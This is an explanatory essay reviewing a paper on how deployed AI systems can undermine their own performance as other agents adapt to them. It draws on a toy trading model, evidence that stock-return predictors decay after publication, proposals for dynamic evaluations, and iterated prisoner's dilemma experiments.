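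Retraining does not lead the fund to the best, or performatively optimal, level of x = 1. If the fund takes the latest r as fixed, every extra unit looks profitable whenever r is below 10. A fund that can go up to x = 3 therefore goes straight there, which raises r to 15. It then stops trading, r falls to zero, and the cycle repeats. If the fund adjusts in small steps instead, it settles at x = 2, which is performatively stable but earns it nothing.

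### Four conditions, and responses that help

Trivedi and colleagues give conditions under which a policy is self-undermining:

1. The other agents best-respond to the policy.
2. Their responses change smoothly as the policy changes.
3. If the others stayed as they are, exploiting the pattern harder would improve deployed performance.
4. The others' responses reduce the system's deployed performance.

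If the responses are also strong enough, the property follows from the chain rule. In the example, a small increase in x changes the deployed payoff at the rate

(10 − r) + (−x) × 5

The first term is the direct gain, and the second is the loss from the extra response. At x = 1.5 they are 2.5 and −7.5, so the payoff falls.

The proof depends on a strong response but does not show that there will be one. The paper treats the size of the response as a measure of how aggressively the system exploits the pattern, but the size also depends on the other agents. If the other traders respond only a tenth as strongly, with r = 0.5x, the best level of x is 10 instead of 1. It is plausible that more capable systems provoke sharper responses, but that is a separate empirical claim, which the proposition doesn't establish.

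The fourth condition matters most because it requires that responses do harm. In a zero-sum game such as Go, a best response always does. The condition fails when agents benefit from adapting to one another. If the traders' response added xr to the payoff instead of subtracting it, the fund would earn 15 at x = 1, rather than the 10 predicted from the training data. A system that introduces a convention does better as more people adopt it, and a navigation service becomes more accurate when users move to whichever service suits them best.

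The paper uses pricing algorithms as an example, but they fit its argument poorly. When rival algorithms adapted to each other in simulations, their profits recovered at customers' expense, and the firm's J_deploy does not include customers' losses. Harm of this kind is covered by a separate quantity, equilibrium selection risk, which is the loss in social welfare when a deployed system moves a group from one equilibrium's basin of attraction to that of a worse one. For the population that moved from a convention worth 3 to each person to one worth 2, the loss would be 1 per person.

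### Stock-return predictors after publication

Finance has long records of what happens to a pattern once others know about it. Researchers have published hundreds of company characteristics that predict how shares will perform. For example, companies that invest heavily tend to have lower returns afterwards.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 such predictors from 80 studies. For each one, they calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of shares with the best prospects according to the predictor and selling short the fifth with the worst. (A short seller profits when the price falls.)

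| Period | Average length | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 323 months | 0.58% a month |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 26% lower |
| After publication | 156 months | 58% lower |

The middle period separates overfitting from traders' responses. Researchers who try many characteristics will find some that predicted returns only by chance, and these stop working when the sample ends, whether or not anyone publishes the result. Traders can respond to publication only later. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that overfitting can explain, since some traders will have read drafts and acted early. They attribute at least the remaining 32 percentage points to traders who learned of the predictor from the publication.

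Trading records support this reading. After publication, trading volume in the affected shares was 18.7% higher. Short sellers also shifted towards shares predicted to do badly. The difference in short selling between these and the shares predicted to do well rose from 0.14% of all shares during the original sample period to 0.31% between then and publication, and 0.46% after publication. Published predictors also began to rise and fall together, as they would if the same traders were using them.

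Predictors with higher original returns declined more, as expected if stronger patterns attract more traders. But overfitting has the same effect, because the returns most inflated by luck also decline the most.

### Disputes over the cause

The share of the decline due to each cause is uncertain. In a 2013 draft with 82 characteristics, McLean and Pontiff estimated the two declines at about 10% and 35%. In the final study, controlling for everything that affected all predictors in the same month changes the estimates to 31% and 53%. This attributes about 23 points to publication, compared with 32 without that control.

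Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, point out that the 26% estimate is imprecise and the true share of bias could be anywhere from zero to 46%. They prefer estimates based on how much stronger the published results are than chance would produce, which put bias at only 10 to 15% of the original returns. Most of the decline would then be a real change in the market.

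A real change may not be a response to publication. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) mechanically searched 29,000 accounting ratios for predictors of returns during the published studies' sample periods. After those periods, the published predictors kept 53% of their return and the mechanically found ones kept 51%. This similarity is hard to explain if traders mainly learn from journals. It doesn't rule out that explanation, because many of the ratios resemble published predictors, so traders acting on the published ones could have reduced the returns of both.

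Luck alone does not explain the accounting ratios' performance. When Chen and colleagues searched portfolios based on the letters in companies' ticker symbols, which should predict nothing, the returns fell to about zero after the sample period.

A general fall in returns after 2004 also explains much of the decline. For predictors not originally explained as a reward for risk, the drop in returns after the original sample period disappears once the analysis accounts for this fall. Some researchers attribute the fall to the internet and others to learning from publications. If faster and cheaper trading caused it, the patterns still weakened because traders exploited them, but technology triggered the change.

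*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a 2021 study of 72 predictors, adds to the doubt. Returns relative to risk fell by about half after publication, and the publication date best predicted the size of the drop. More recently published predictors declined more, perhaps because traders now react faster, or because researchers now search harder and overfit more. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a predictor did little to improve the prediction.

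The decline is well established, and traders probably caused part of it, but the evidence does not show how much of their response was to publication. Around half of the return from the patterns survived. For AI developers, the most useful part is the three-period comparison. A difference between training and deployment combines the effects of agents' responses, overfitting and outside events. A test on fresh data just before release gives a baseline that the responses have not yet affected.

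### Four requirements for a dynamic test

An evaluation consists of a test distribution D and a rule for scoring the system's behaviour on it. The evaluation is static if D does not depend on the system, however many tasks it includes. In a dynamic evaluation, D depends on the policy π because other agents adapt to π during the test. Trivedi and colleagues set four requirements for such a test:

1. The other agents must adapt strategically, not randomly, and testers must check the way they adapt against real deployment.
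2. The agents anticipate a system that anticipates them, so testers must decide where to cut off this regress.
3. Testers must say which kind of equilibrium the score refers to.
4. Scores must be comparable across runs, systems and groups of agents.

The fund example shows why these requirements matter. Suppose testers underestimate the other traders' response and simulate r = 2x when in fact r = 5x. Their test recommends x = 2.5, at which the fund loses 6.25. This is better than losing 15 at x = 3, the level a static test would recommend, but worse than not trading. The kind of equilibrium also matters, even when the testers use the correct response. If the fund commits to a level and the others respond, its best score is 5. If both sides keep adjusting to each other in small steps, its score is 0.

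Comparability is difficult because a ranking can depend on the opponents, as it did for the Diplomacy agents.

The paper discusses five ways to build a dynamic test:

| Method | Who adapts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated societies, such as Melting Pot and Concordia | Simulated agents | They may not respond as real people or programs would |
| Repeated sessions with people | Participants who return after a break | The people and the timescale may not match deployment |
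| Adaptive red-teaming | Attackers that learn between attempts | Most current tests use single attempts or fixed batches |
| Prediction markets | Traders betting on events that the system affects | The traders and their incentives may differ from those in deployment |
| Reweighted records of past use | Nobody yet | Including strategic responses is an unsolved problem |

Trivedi and colleagues conclude that no existing approach meets all four requirements. The approaches they assess include Melting Pot and Concordia, which two of them, Leibo and Vezhnevets, helped to develop. They also note that tests for dangerous capabilities usually script the other agents' behaviour.

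The Go experiments come closer to meeting the requirements than this verdict suggests. Their opponents adapted as real attackers could, the score was a lower bound on exploitability, and freezing the program limited the regress to one step. The researchers also reported the opponent's training compute and the program's amount of search, so others can compare results. But Go is zero-sum and has a clear winner. Testing a medical or hiring system would require a realistic model of patients or applicants, which is much harder to obtain than a strong Go opponent.

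### Agents that infer their counterpart during play

Developers can also try to build systems that adapt to new partners during an interaction. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied this using the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents played 100 rounds at a time.

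Each learning agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn opponent that followed a fixed rule. Each rule consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Nobody told the agents whom they were facing, so they had to work it out from the moves so far.

Agents trained in this way came to cooperate with each other under two different learning methods. Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up. Agents ended up defecting when they trained only with other learners, and also when they were given the opponent's identity or rule at the start and so didn't have to infer it.

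Further experiments suggest why. An agent trained only against the fixed rules learned to identify its opponent and settle on a best response within a single game. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation the other player's best response while keeping a larger share of the gains. When two agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other, each made the other more cooperative.

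The frozen agent is an example of a train-test-deploy gap. It would pass any test against the fixed rules it trained with, but its skill at adapting to them made it exploitable by an opponent that learns. Adapting during play therefore helps with unfamiliar partners but does not replace a test against adaptive ones. The cooperation result also comes from one small game, in which the same two players meet 100 times in a row.

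### Objections and replies

One objection is that adaptation makes prediction harder but not impossible, so a capable enough system could learn to anticipate how others will respond. Trivedi and colleagues reply that there is no record of how people respond to a system that has never existed. They add that other agents may react to the prediction itself, and that there are too many possible combinations of behaviour to model.

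The lack of past data is the strongest of these points, but experiments can partly make up for it, as they did in Nairobi, where rules based on measured responses held up better than ordinary ones. Prediction can still work when people react to it. In the market with three firms, a forecast of the equilibrium price stayed correct even when the firms acted on it. A system that knew the other traders' response would choose x = 1. Prediction is less reliable when small details may decide which of several equilibria the agents reach.

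Another part of their reply would apply even to a perfect forecaster. In an open society, people must be able to challenge decisions that affect them, so a system that predicts everyone's reactions and imposes the best outcome would not be acceptable. This is a political argument about what such a system should be allowed to do.

Others expect competition to produce cooperation unaided, because users and regulators will reject systems that do not cooperate. Supporters of the proposal reply that this happens only if agents meet repeatedly, recognise one another, and have reputations and ways to punish, and if selection works before too much damage is done. Many AI systems interact anonymously or through intermediaries, and their developers can retrain them at any time. The reply fits the experiments of Weis and colleagues, in which self-interested agents learned to cooperate only when they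 met repeatedly and faced a deliberately varied set of opponents. Cooperation between systems is also not always desirable, since pricing algorithms can collude.

The last objection is that AI systems have not yet caused a catastrophic failure of coordination, so it would be better to wait for evidence. In reply, Trivedi and colleagues point to political polarisation linked to recommendation algorithms, to collusive pricing and to the Flash Crash, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading played a part. They also cite the Collingridge dilemma, which says that a technology is hard to change by the time its harms are obvious. The dilemma is a good reason to start testing early, particularly as tests cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. But it doesn't show how likely that harm is, and the evidence for that is only as good as the examples.

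### What the examples measure

To measure a response, a study has to compare how others behave with and without the system, or before and after a change in it. To show that a system undermines itself, the study also has to find that the system performs worse once others have responded. Few of the paper's examples do both.

| Example | Evidence cited | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive text | Comparison of writing with and without suggestions | People write more uniformly when they see suggestions |
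| Satellite navigation | Comparison of users' spatial memory | Regular users form weaker mental maps |
| Trading bots in cryptocurrency | Records of bots outbidding one another | Programs respond to one another in a real market |
| Pricing algorithms | Simulations | Algorithms respond to price cuts, but in a simplified market |
| Advertising auctions | A statistical method that assumes bidders learn | Little about whether they do |
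| Electricity grids | Analysis of scenarios | Many devices reacting at once could cause swings in demand |
| Copyright and content moderation | Descriptions of rule changes | A plausible sequence of moves, with no comparison |
| Restaurant bookings and radiology | Invented scenarios | Nothing beyond illustration |

Trivedi and colleagues call the loss of human skills the "empirical signature of the self-undermining property". The studies they cite measure an effect on people, which may be serious in its own right. They do not show that navigation software gives worse directions because its users have forgotten the way, and users' dependence could even make the software more valuable to its owner. The predictive-text studies find that writing becomes more uniform, but they do not test what happens when a later model trains on that writing.

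Car insurance that tracks driving is a better example of a response, since drivers have a financial reason to change their behaviour. But if they drive more safely, the insurer pays fewer claims, and the fourth condition fails. Another of the examples suggests that adaptation can be slow. The same cryptocurrency often sold at different prices on different exchanges for days at a time, even though traders could have profited from the difference and their trades would have closed it.
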